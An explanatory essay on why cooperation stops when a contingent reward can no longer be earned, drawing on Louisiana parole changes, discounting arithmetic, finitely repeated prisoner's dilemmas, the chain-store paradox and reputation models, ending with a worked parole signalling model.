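# Why cooperation ends when a promised reward can no longer be earned

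## When good conduct is worth its cost to someone waiting for a reward

A contingent reward is a future benefit that a person gets only if their conduct meets a condition. Examples include early release from prison, promotion, re-election and the next loan. People who want such a reward have their own reason to behave well, so whoever offers it doesn't have to watch their every move. Economists, game theorists and criminologists have studied how well this works, and what happens when people come to think that good behaviour will no longer earn the reward.

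A prisoner might keep the rules only because a board may grant him parole, which is release before the end of a sentence at the board's discretion. If the state then abolishes early release, keeping the rules is as hard as before, since he still has to walk away from fights, turn down contraband and swallow insults. But good conduct can no longer earn him early release, so he has no reason left to behave.

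Something close to this happened in Louisiana. According to Axios' *Louisiana eliminates parole and reduces "good time" early release* (2024), the state ended parole for adults convicted from 1 August 2024 and cut back good-time credit, a fixed reduction of a sentence for avoiding serious infractions. Prison Policy Initiative's *An Act of Regression* argued that this removes a major incentive to avoid confrontations and follow prison rules. That is a forecast by opponents of the law, though a natural one. An important difference from the imagined case is that the state did not take the reward away from people already partway towards it. Parole Project's *Our Perspective on Louisiana’s 2024 Crime Special Session* notes that prisoners who were already eligible for parole stayed eligible, and that the good-time changes did not affect anyone already in prison. The Louisiana Legislature's bill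 likewise limits the loss of credits to people who commit an offence on or after 1 August 2024.

### The basic condition

The agent is the one who must behave well to get the reward. The promiser offers the reward and decides whether the agent has earned it. In prison, the promiser is the state, often acting through a board. Defection means taking the immediate gain from bad conduct instead of cooperating. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 90 if it is one period away and as 81 if it is two.

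The most important term is the stake, which is the difference that good conduct makes to the agent's expected reward. The stake is distinct from the size of the reward, which in prison can be very large. Polinsky and Shavell, who model the practice of altering sentences after conviction, cite an estimate that parole and credits lower state prisoners' sentences by 54 percent. But a prisoner who would get most of that reduction however he behaved has only a small stake in it.

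The chance of success alone also doesn't show how much someone gains by behaving well. 710 KEEL's *New law in Louisiana drastically changes inmate parole early release*, a local radio station's article that draws on the parole board's annual report, gives 790 parole hearings among some 29,000 prisoners in the year before the change, and 387 grants, or about 49 percent of those heard. If prisoners with bad records won parole at the same rate, good conduct made no difference at the hearing, but if they never won it, good conduct raised the chance of parole from zero to nearly half.

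Now let R be the reward, c the cost of behaving well for one period, δ the discount factor and n the number of periods left before the promiser pays. Let p be the chance of the reward if the agent behaves well throughout, and p₀ the chance if he does not. Good conduct pays when

(p − p₀) × δⁿ × R > c × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δⁿ⁻¹)

The left side is the present value of the stake. The right side is the discounted cost of all remaining periods, the first of which the agent bears immediately. It excludes costs he has already borne because he cannot recover them whatever he does.

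*Deterrence and the Optimality of Rewarding Prisoners for Good Behavior*, a theoretical article, addresses the worry that time off makes prison less unpleasant and so weakens the deterrence of crime. It argues that the state can choose time off or parole that just offsets the prisoner's burden of behaving well, which is the borderline case of this comparison. The state then gets the good conduct while making the prospect of prison hardly any milder.

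For example, suppose the reward is 100, good conduct costs 5 per period, the discount factor is 0.9, and any lapse forfeits the reward, so p₀ is zero. With five periods left, the discounted costs are 5, 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28, or about 20.5 in total, and the discounted reward is about 59. Good conduct is therefore worth its cost only if it raises the chance of the reward by at least 20.5/59, or about 35 percentage points. With one period left, the cost is 5 and the discounted reward is 90, so the required increase is only about 6 points.

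| Periods left | Needed rise in the chance of the reward, discount factor 0.9 | The same, discount factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 7 points |
| 2 | 12 points | 17 points |
| 3 | 19 points | 32 points |
| 4 | 26 points | 53 points |
| 5 | 35 points | 82 points |
| 10 | 93 points | no rise is enough |

Since a lapse forfeits everything in this example, p is just the agent's confidence that the promiser will pay if he keeps his side. An agent who puts this at 30 percent carries on with four periods left and gives up with five. Doubt therefore destroys distant promises first. With ten periods to go, the agent has to be at least 93 percent sure, and with eleven even complete certainty is not enough. (In a repeated game with a known last round and no prize after it, the weak point is the end, and backward induction carries the trouble towards the start.)

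The needed rise also shrinks as fewer periods remain. Someone who found good conduct worthwhile with five periods left will find it more clearly so with four, provided his confidence holds. Bad news that cuts his confidence to 20 percent ends his cooperation if it comes early, but not if it comes with three periods left.

Impatience has a similar effect, as the right-hand column of the table shows, and some evidence suggests that people who commit crimes are very impatient. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* uses a large sample of felony arrests to test whether Americans offend less once they turn 18 and face longer incarceration. Patient people should offend noticeably less, but the response was small, and the study concludes that potential offenders are extremely impatient, myopic, or both. It is not clear how far this applies to prisoners, who are reminded of their release date every day.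 A teenager may also be patient but not have the adult penalty in mind. Still, if prisoners' discount factors are near 0.7, a promise of release many years away will do little to improve conduct at the start of a sentence.

A promiser can make up for some doubt and impatience by offering a larger reward. Doubling the reward to 200 halves every figure in the table. But a larger reward doesn't help when p and p₀ are equal, because the reward is multiplied by the difference between them, which is zero.

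### Five ways a stake disappears

Here, a reward is attainable when the agent can still raise the chance of getting it by behaving well. This can stop being true in five ways: the promiser abolishes the reward, the agent has already forfeited it, time has run out, the agent does not believe the promiser, or the reward is already secure.

Abolition is the case of the prisoner at the start. Forfeiture is less visible, since the reward still exists and other people are still earning it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and conflict, saw the same problem in threats. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), he argued that pain can influence a victim only if it seems to depend on his behaviour. The prospect of certain death may stun a man, but it "gives him no choice". In a companion chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only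 if the other person also believes that he will be safe if he stops. He gave an example of forfeiture from his own household. He would vaguely warn a child that bad behaviour would make him angry, and another child would ruin the threat by observing that "Daddy's mad already." The first child then had no reason to behave, because good behaviour could no longer prevent the anger.

An agent runs out of time when he can no longer meet the condition before the promiser decides. WTOP's *New Louisiana law allows incarcerated people to get time off* (2026) describes a law, signed in April 2026, under which prisoners can earn 90 days off their sentences for an associate degree. Such a degree normally takes about two years, so a prisoner with six months to serve and no credits has no stake in the offer, even though the state would honour it. Schelling's military example is a threat to bomb next Thursday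 unless the other side has left by next month. The bombing would come before anyone could tell whether the other side had complied.

Disbelief has the best experimental evidence of the five, most of it from small children. *Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) tested 28 children between three and a half and almost six years old. A researcher twice asked each child to wait for something better, first new art supplies and then nicer stickers. She brought them to half the children but returned to the other half empty-handed and apologised. She then gave each child a marshmallow and promised two if the child could wait for her to return, which took up to 15 minutes. Children who had seen her keep her word waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds for those she had let down. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full time, compared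 with one of 14 in the second.

Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, ran a larger version with 75 children aged three and four. The full 15 minutes was waited out by 72 percent of children when the experimenter had kept her promises, 40 percent when she had failed to produce what she promised, and 28 percent when she had said she was saving the best things for herself and brought the child something lesser. The effect appeared again but was much weaker. The earlier experiment had only 14 children per group, so chance probably exaggerated its gap. Neither experiment found a difference in mood that would explain the result. Promises can also increase waiting. In *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025), five- and six-year-olds who depended on a partner waited longer when the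 partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure.

People tend to miss the remaining way to lose a stake, which is for the reward to be already guaranteed. A prisoner whose release date cannot change has p and p₀ both equal to 1, while a prisoner who can never leave has both equal to 0. The difference is zero in both cases, so a guaranteed reward provides no more incentive than an impossible one. The two prisoners will feel very different about their lives, and may behave differently for that reason, but neither has anything to gain from the promiser by behaving well.

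Psychologists test this directly. They call p − p₀ the contingency, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* defines as the probability of an outcome given an action minus its probability without the action. Ersche, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits*, gave men a button that paid 20 pence with probability 0.60 when pressed. In some blocks of trials the coin also came when they did not press, first with probability 0.30 and then with probability 0.60. In that last condition the money was as easy to get as before, but pressing no longer made it more likely. The 42 healthy men pressed less. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so the experiment cannot show how large a stake has to be, only that people respond when it falls to zero.

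Evidence from workplaces is less clear. Many executive bonus plans pay nothing below a profit threshold and nothing extra above a maximum. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* describes Healy's 1985 finding that managers used accounting entries to lower reported earnings both below the threshold, where the bonus was out of reach, and above the maximum, where they already had all of it. This is the symmetry the idea predicts. But Holthausen and co-authors could not reproduce all of Healy's findings ten years later, and Gaver and co-authors found the opposite pattern, so bonus plans illustrate the idea but don't prove it.

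### Belief, and what the condition leaves out

The p and p₀ in the condition are the agent's own estimates, and he acts on them even when they are wrong. In the experiment by Kidd and her co-authors, every child got three extra marshmallows at the end, including those who had eaten the first one straight away. The children who gave up early did so because they were mistaken about what was coming. Ersche and colleagues saw the opposite mistake. Their 48 participants with cocaine use disorder kept pressing after it had stopped making a difference, and many of them still said that it worked. Across all participants in that condition, men who thought pressing was more effective tended to press more (a correlation of 0.51).

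Mistaken beliefs about a reward can hurt or help the promiser. A Louisiana prisoner who was eligible for parole before August 2024, and who heard only that the state had eliminated parole, could lose his reason to behave even though he was still eligible. A prisoner who didn't know he had lost his chance at parole would keep behaving well.

The condition also omits several things that keep people cooperating. One is habit. By Ersche and colleagues' measure, 7 percent of the healthy men and 25 percent of the patients carried on out of habit, pressing about as often when it was useless as when it was rewarded. Another is conscience. WTOP describes a former Louisiana prisoner named Amos who took up education in prison to change himself and never got a formal benefit for it, such as a shorter sentence.

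Someone who can no longer earn one reward may still behave well to earn others. A prisoner with no chance of parole may still want visits, a better job or a quiet wing. Professors are in a similar position after tenure, which makes their jobs permanently secure. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*, which summarizes research by Tripodi, Wang, Jones and colleagues, reports that publication rates after tenure fell in some disciplines but mostly held steady in laboratory fields such as biology and medicine. A plausible explanation is that laboratory scientists still have grants to win and teams to keep going.

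All of these can enter the condition through c, if c stands for the cost of behaving well minus whatever else the agent gets from it. For someone who dislikes violence, or who would lose his visits after a fight, c may be zero or negative, and he behaves well with no promise at all. The prediction that cooperation stops when the stake disappears therefore applies only to agents whose c is positive and who would not cooperate without the contingent reward.

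## Repeated games with a known end

In the prison examples, the promiser takes no part in the daily good conduct and gives the reward when it is finished. Many people cooperate without such a reward. Two neighbours keep lending each other tools because each expects the other to do the same next month. Each is both agent and promiser, and the contingent reward is the other's future cooperation. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly.

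The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives the following:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). If they play once, both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only his own choice.

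### The endless game

Now suppose they play forever, and each cooperates until the other defects, after which he defects in every remaining round. Someone who keeps cooperating gets 3 per round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. Someone who defects gets 5 once and then 1 per round. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.5, the 2 gained by defecting today equals the present value of losing 2 in every later round.

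The threat of permanent retaliation is believable because once each player expects the other to defect, defecting is his own best reply. A discount factor above 0.5 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, a result called the folk theorem. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the version used here, in which the punishment is a return to the one-shot equilibrium, to work by Friedman in 1971.

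The factor δ can represent the probability of another round instead of impatience. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) uses this reading, under which the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). If the probability is 0.8, the players expect five rounds, counting the present one. Cooperating throughout is then worth 15, and defecting is worth 9.

Then they hear that one of them will probably have to move away, and the probability falls to 0.4. Cooperating is now worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, so both defect in the very next round. Neither had broken a promise, and the payoffs in each round are the same as before, but the news has changed the continuation value, which is the expected value to a player of everything still to come, given the record so far. Before the news, cooperating today rather than defecting raised a player's continuation value by 8. Now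 it raises it by 1.33, which is less than the 2 a player gains immediately by defecting, a gain the news didn't change.

If the probability of another round had fallen only from 0.8 to 0.6, the stake would have been 3, which is still enough to sustain cooperation. In this model, cooperation continues until the probability drops below the threshold and then stops, rather than declining in proportion to the players' prospects. Impatient players need a higher probability of another round, because it is multiplied by their discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the probability has to be at least 0.56.

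### Ten rounds

Suppose instead that both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. Backward induction solves such a game by finding the best move in the last round, then working back to the first.

Nothing comes after round ten, so the players treat it as a single dilemma and both defect, whatever happened earlier. In round nine, a player would gladly give up 2 to get cooperation in round ten, but he can't get it, because the other player will defect in round ten anyway. So both defect in round nine too. Cooperating in round eight therefore can't bring cooperation in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones is called unravelling.

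In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) state formally that always defecting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it remains an equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories in which a player did something unexpected. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

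It is tempting to think that the damage should be limited to round ten, with nine good rounds before it. But the reward for cooperating in any round is cooperation in the rounds that follow. If both players plan to cooperate up to some point and defect from then on, each of them can do better by starting one round earlier than the other expects:

| Round in which both plan to start defecting | Total for each, if both keep to the plan | Total for a player who starts one round earlier |
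|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 30 |
| 9 | 26 | 28 |
| 8 | 24 | 26 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | no earlier round |

Each player can gain 2 points by breaking any plan except the last, so they end up with 10 points each when they could have had 30. The table doesn't discount later points, so even perfect patience doesn't help. Playing a thousand rounds instead of ten wouldn't help either.

Players in a repeated game with a known end have no reward to earn after the last round, unlike a prisoner waiting for parole, and learning of the end early harms them more than learning of it late. If two players have been cooperating in a game they thought was endless, and they learn after round four that round ten will be the last, backward induction leads them to defect from round five onward. They lose six rounds in which they could have helped each other.

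Cooperation can unravel even without a last round, as long as the players foresee a time after which it will no longer be worthwhile. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player loses 3. The probability of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards one half without ever reaching it. With these payoffs, permanent retaliation sustains cooperation only if that probability is at least 0.6. It eventually drops below 0.6 for good, and from then on both players defect. Knowing this, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first round, even though another round is almost certain at first. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the threshold is 0.5, which the probability never crosses, and cooperation can survive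 if the fall is slow enough.

### A last stage that can serve as a reward

Cooperation fails in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma because the last round has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that finite games can support cooperation when the last round has more than one equilibrium.

In a two-round example, the first round is the dilemma above. In the second, each player picks A or B. If both pick A they get 4 each, if both pick B they get 1 each, and if they pick differently they get nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, since a player who switches alone ends up with nothing. The players agree to pick A if both cooperated in the first round and B if anyone defected.

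A player gets 3 + 4δ by cooperating and 5 + δ by defecting. Cooperation therefore requires 3 + 4δ ≥ 5 + δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. The players cooperate in the dilemma even though they will never play it again and have no promiser or contract.

| Second stage | Value of cooperating first | Value of defecting first | When cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome only after cooperation | 3 + 4δ | 5 + δ | δ at least 2/3 |
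| No good outcome exists | 3 + δ | 5 + δ | Never |
| Good outcome whatever happened | 3 + 4δ | 5 + 4δ | Never |

The lower two rows show the impossible reward and the guaranteed reward again, and defecting gains the players 2 in both. If the two outcomes of the second stage were worth 104 and 101, the threshold would still be 2/3. If they were worth 3 and 1, only a perfectly patient player would be willing to cooperate, and if the difference were any smaller, nobody would.

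A modest reward at the end can also sustain cooperation in a long game. Suppose all ten rounds of the dilemma come before the coordination stage, and any defection leads to defection for the rest of the dilemma and then to the bad outcome. Cooperation is hardest to sustain in the tenth round, where it requires δ to be at least 2/3. A player who defects in round nine loses his partner's cooperation in round ten as well as the good outcome afterwards. At a discount factor of 2/3, he gains 2 but loses about 2.67. Players who defect earlier lose even more. Benoît and Krishna generalise this in their 1998 synthesis by treating any repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game". They show that what players can sustain depends on whether the end-game holds a large enough threat. That threat stops cooperation from unravelling at the end, so in earlier rounds players can deter defection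 in the usual way, by punishing it in later rounds.

According to the 1985 theorem, players in a long enough finite game can, under weak conditions, come close to any feasible average payoff that gives each of them at least what he could secure for himself. The main condition is that each player has two equilibria of the one-shot game that he values differently. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because it has only one equilibrium. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that only one player needs such a pair at the start, provided that threats against him can be used to create a better and a worse outcome for the next player, and so on until everyone has something to lose.

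The scheme can fail because punishing a defector also hurts the innocent player. If one player defects in the dilemma, the agreement requires both to pick B, which lowers each player's payoff by 3, so the innocent player may prefer to forgive and pick A. But if both players expect forgiveness, the last row of the table applies, and both defect at the start. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate. As the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs shrink either to a single point or to a connected set of efficient payoffs, meaning payoffs at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Renegotiation is therefore a serious threat to cooperation in some games but not in others. In the two-round example, a further equilibrium that gave the defector 1 and the innocent player 4 would help, since the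 innocent player would then have no reason to forgive.

Players whose game lacks a good last stage can sometimes create one. In the mechanism that Salizzoni and colleagues propose, each player may pay a small deposit to a neutral intermediary after every round. The intermediary returns the deposits when the game ends, except those of the first player who defected or stopped paying. If each player has more than 2 on deposit when round ten of the dilemma begins, a player who defects in that round gains 2 but loses a larger deposit, so both cooperate and the unravelling does not start. Paying is voluntary, and each player chooses to pay because it keeps the other cooperating. In a long game the deposits can be small. Their discounted cost stays below a fixed limit while the sum on deposit keeps growing, and in the prisoner's dilemma two or three rounds can be enough. The players can fund the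 reward themselves, but they still need a trustworthy intermediary who sees what they do and follows the refund rule.

### The chain-store paradox

Many people who follow the induction for ten rounds find each step convincing but the conclusion hard to believe. The economist Reinhard Selten sharpened this conflict with a different game in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published in 1978. In the game, a chain has shops in several towns and faces one possible competitor in each. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets out the version with 20 towns. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened before. If a competitor stays out, he gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If he enters and the chain accepts him peacefully, both get 2. If the chain instead starts a price war, both get 0.

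In town 20 the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it accepts competitor 20 and earns 2 rather than starting a price war and earning 0. Competitor 20 foresees this and enters. A price war in town 19 therefore cannot keep competitor 20 out, so the chain accepts competitor 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain earns 40.

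A sensible manager would probably fight. Each price war costs the chain 2, and each competitor who stays away is worth 3 more than one who enters. In one possible course of events that Trockel works out, the chain fights the first seven competitors and earns nothing from them, and the next nine are scared off. Those nine towns bring in 45, which is more than the 40 the chain would earn by never fighting, even if it earns nothing in the last four.

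Selten thought that competitors would be deterred in practice, but he did not claim to have found a mistake in the induction. For him, the paradox was that plausible behaviour disagreed with game-theoretic reasoning, and he saw the same difficulty in the finite prisoner's dilemma. He attributed the disagreement to the limits of human rationality. He proposed a theory in which people make decisions at three levels, so that someone can understand the induction and still not act on it.

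Other economists kept the players rational and changed what they know. The best-known answer is that competitors may stay out if they think there is even a small chance that the chain likes fighting, which gives an ordinary chain a reason to build a reputation for it. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed more generally that players should still reason backwards, but should attach a probability to every later choice instead of assuming they know what others will do. Such a competitor enters only if he thinks the chance of a price war is below one half, because only then does he expect to earn more than the 1 he gets by staying out. After seven price wars in a row, few people would put the chance that low.

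Trockel keeps both full rationality and certainty about the payoffs by supposing that the chain settles its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered. A plan to fight doesn't lower the chain's payoff if the competitor stays out, so "stay out, plan to fight" becomes a second equilibrium alongside "enter, accept". He admits that this second equilibrium is not very plausible in a single town, but argues that it becomes more plausible as the number of towns grows. His version resembles the coordination stage above, because the last town now has two equilibria, one good for the chain and one bad. It is debatable whether this is the same game as Selten's, since Selten's chain decides only after it has seen a competitor enter.

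### What the players must know

The induction is weaker for earlier rounds because it requires the players to know more about each other. In the last round of the dilemma, player A doesn't need to know anything about player B, because defecting gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. To defect in round nine, A must expect B to defect in round ten, so A must know that B is rational. To defect in round eight, A must also know that B knows A is rational, since otherwise B might cooperate in round nine in the hope of a reward. To defect in round one, A needs nine layers of such knowledge. The prediction that people defect in the last round is therefore much safer than the prediction that they never start cooperating.

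Game theorists usually assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents Robert Aumann's theorem that this assumption leads to the backward-induction outcome in a natural class of games where players move in turn and see every earlier move. This class includes the chain-store game. Critics therefore have to dispute the assumption of common knowledge, and some recent work drops it. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), for example, lets players choose what to reveal, so that some know more than others.

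The end of the game must also be common knowledge. Suppose both players know that round ten is the last, but one of them, Anna, isn't sure that the other, Ben, knows it. She thinks there is a probability q that he will still reward cooperation in round ten. If Ben cooperates in round nine, Anna can defect in that round and get 5 + δ, or cooperate and then defect in round ten, for an expected payoff of 3 + δ(1 + 4q). Waiting is better if q is more than 1/(2δ), or about 56 percent at a discount factor of 0.9. Ben may be reasoning about Anna in the same way, and then both have a reason to cooperate in round nine even though both know when the game ends.

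Some philosophers and economists think that common knowledge of rationality cannot support the induction. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, lists Reny, Binmore, Bicchieri, and Pettit and Sugden among those who called the assumptions implausible or even incoherent. Competitor 8's position illustrates their worry. He is supposed to enter because he knows that the chain is rational and that a rational chain accepts newcomers. But he has just watched it fight seven times. Either the chain is not rational or rational chains sometimes fight, and in both cases he has lost his reason to expect that it will accept him. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) raises the same problem for the dilemma, where a player must decide what to conclude if the other cooperates in round one.

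The induction depends on this, even though fully rational players never reach such a position. The chain accepts the first competitor because it believes that seeing a price war would not change what later competitors expect. If a price war would in fact make them less confident, the chain may have a good reason to start one.

Defenders of the induction have two main replies. The first treats any unexpected move as an isolated slip that shows nothing about what the player will do next. This makes the induction consistent, and it is reasonable enough after one price war, but hardly after seven. The second reply weakens the assumption about what players believe. Pettit and Sugden had objected that players are not entitled to believe that they will be rational in later rounds. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) answers that the induction only requires that players do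 not believe they will be irrational later. This is easier to accept at the start of a game, when nothing has happened to suggest irrationality. It is less clear that it helps competitor 8, who has seen seven moves that the theory ruled out.

Another objection is that people may not optimise exactly. Defecting in the last round gains 2 points, which averages 0.2 per round over ten rounds and 0.02 over a hundred. Roy Radner showed that players who are content to come close to their best average payoff can cooperate in a long finite game. Benoît and Krishna point out that a loss that is tiny on average can be large compared with what remains. In round ten, the only round left, a player who forgoes the 2 points gets 3 instead of 5.

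Benoît and Krishna are more critical of Ariel Rubinstein, who argued that people generally see even short repeated games of fixed length as endless, and that theorists should model them that way. They find it odd that otherwise rational players would mistake twenty rounds for an infinite number. They also note that the endless model gives little reason to expect behaviour to change near the end, although real players typically do change theirs.

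## Reputation models: behaving well in order to be released

Backward induction requires each player to know what the other wants, but people can rarely rule out that the other player simply prefers to cooperate. Game theorists call a hidden trait like this a player's type. For example, a parole board can't directly observe whether a prisoner has reformed or is merely self-interested. His reputation is what others believe about his type, and they revise that belief as they see how he behaves. In 1982, three articles showed that a little doubt about types gives self-interested players a reason to behave well for most of a long game, even when everyone knows when it will end.

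### A small doubt in a long game

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) changed one assumption of the finite dilemma. Suppose Anna is self-interested but thinks there is a small probability q that Ben always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Anna's previous move. Otherwise, Ben is self-interested too. The payoffs are unchanged.

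A tit-for-tat player never defects first. If Ben defects first, Anna knows that he is self-interested, and by backward induction both defect for the rest of the game. Ben therefore gets at most 5 points in that round and 1 in each later round, 4 more than if both defected throughout.

Anna has a reason to try cooperating until Ben first defects, and defecting from then on. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, she gets 3 points per round instead of 1. If he doesn't, she loses at most one point, in the round when he first defects. With n rounds left, this plan is worth at least 2qn − 1 points more than mutual defection. At q = 0.1 and with 100 rounds left, that is 19 points.

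Ben can share in this gain by pretending to play tit-for-tat, since a tit-for-tat player never ends up more than 5 points behind his opponent. Kreps and colleagues show that if Ben cooperates now, he risks losing 1 point this round but can expect at least 2q(n − 2) − 7 points more than mutual defection afterwards. Cooperating is better than defecting when this gain minus the 1 point, 2q(n − 2) − 8, is greater than 4. A self-interested Ben is therefore certain to copy tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds when q = 0.1.

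Anna may still defect, but she loses points when she does, so she can't do it often. The number of rounds in which either player defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. At q = 0.1 the limit is 330, so both players cooperate in at least 670 rounds of a 1,000-round game and at least 9,670 rounds of a 10,000-round game. In the equilibria where the players couldn't both do better, neither defects until 63 or fewer rounds remain.

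These limits are very loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, Anna is certain that Ben plays tit-for-tat, so she should defect only in the last round, but the formula allows for defection in the last ten. The theorem is also of little use for short games. With ten rounds left, it guarantees Ben's cooperation only when q is above 3/4, although he may well cooperate at lower values.

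Ben eventually defects because his reputation loses value while the gain from defecting stays the same. With 100 rounds left, Anna's good opinion can bring him many rounds of cooperation. In the last round it can't bring him anything, so he defects if he is self-interested. Anna knows this, so she becomes less willing to cooperate as that round approaches.

The last rounds of the dilemma are complicated, but Kreps and Wilson (1982) worked out every round of the chain-store game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. Suppose competitors think there is a probability p that the chain enjoys price wars and always fights. In the last town only such a chain would fight, so the last competitor stays out if p is above 1/2.

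If p is below 1/2 in the next-to-last town, an ordinary chain fights there just often enough that a price war raises the last competitor's belief to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, his belief after a price war is p divided by the overall probability of a price war, so that probability must be 2p. The next-to-last competitor stays out if 2p is above 1/2, which means p above 1/4. The threshold halves for each earlier town, to 1/8, 1/16 and so on.

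With ten towns left, the threshold is 1/1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain likes fighting is enough to keep a competitor out. In the 20-town game, the first 11 competitors stay away. An ordinary chain earns 55 from those towns without fighting a price war and can expect another 18 from the remaining nine, for a total of 73 instead of 40. But a chain that cares too little about the future, with a discount factor below 0.4, accepts the first competitor who enters, and competitors know that it will.

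In Milgrom and Roberts (1982), *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, the cost of a price war varies between firms, and only the firm knows its cost. A firm that will fight when five towns are left will also fight when ten are left, and firms with high costs give up first. If the same holds for good conduct, the agents who find it hardest will stop earliest. A group's cooperation could then decline gradually even though each member stops abruptly.

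### Which doubts are enough

Whether cooperation survives depends on what kind of person Anna thinks Ben might be. Kreps and colleagues also considered the case where Ben may enjoy mutual cooperation, so that he would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit her. If Anna is known to be self-interested, she will defect in the last round. Ben will then defect in that round even if he enjoys mutual cooperation, and cooperation unravels as before. Cooperation can survive if each player thinks the other may enjoy it, but permanent defection is then also an equilibrium.

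However, the doubt can be very indirect. Anna may know for certain that Ben is self-interested, but if Ben isn't sure that she knows, he may keep playing tit-for-tat to try to fool her. Anna then pretends to be fooled, because she also gains from the cooperation.

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could make such a model produce almost any behaviour by choosing the right small doubt about a player's type, and we can't tell from game theory which doubts people really have. The models therefore show that early cooperation can be rational, but predicting it in a particular case requires knowing which types people believe in. Parole is a promising case because boards and prisoners both assume that some prisoners reform.

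### A parole model

Suppose that 30 of every 100 prisoners have reformed and always keep the rules. The other 70 are self-interested, and they lose 2 by keeping the rules and gain 10 from being released. The board sees whether a prisoner kept the rules but not whether he has reformed. It gains as much by releasing a reformed prisoner as it loses by releasing an unreformed one, so it releases a prisoner only if it thinks the probability that he has reformed is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, it is indifferent between releasing him and keeping him. Only self-interested prisoners break the rules, so the board keeps anyone who breaks them in prison.

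The self-interested prisoners can't all behave in equilibrium. If they did, the board would learn nothing from a clean record, would still put the probability of reform at 0.3, and would release nobody, so none of them would have a reason to behave. They can't all misbehave either, because then a clean record would prove that a prisoner had reformed. The board would release everyone who had one, and a self-interested prisoner could give up 2 by behaving and gain 10 from release.

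So some of them behave. Let s be the probability that a self-interested prisoner does so. By Bayes' rule, the board's belief about a prisoner with a clean record is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7s). If this were above 0.5, the board would release all such prisoners and every prisoner would behave. If it were below 0.5, the board would release none of them and no self-interested prisoner would behave. It must therefore equal 0.5:

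0.3/(0.3 + 0.7s) = 0.5, so 0.7s = 0.3 and s = 3/7

Now let r be the probability that the board releases a prisoner with a clean record. Self-interested prisoners are willing to go either way only if the expected reward equals the cost:

10r = 2, so r = 0.2

Of the 100 prisoners, 60 have clean records. Half of those 60 have reformed, and the other half are self-interested. The board releases 12, of whom 6 have reformed. Another 24 reformed prisoners stay in prison despite their clean records, because the board can't tell them from the self-interested ones.

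| Case | Self-interested prisoners who behave | Chance of release with a clean record | Well-behaved prisoners out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3/7, or 43% | 20% | 60 |
| Release abolished | none | 0% | 30 |
| Release worth 1 | none | 100% | 30 |
| Release worth 20 | 3/7, or 43% | 10% | 60 |
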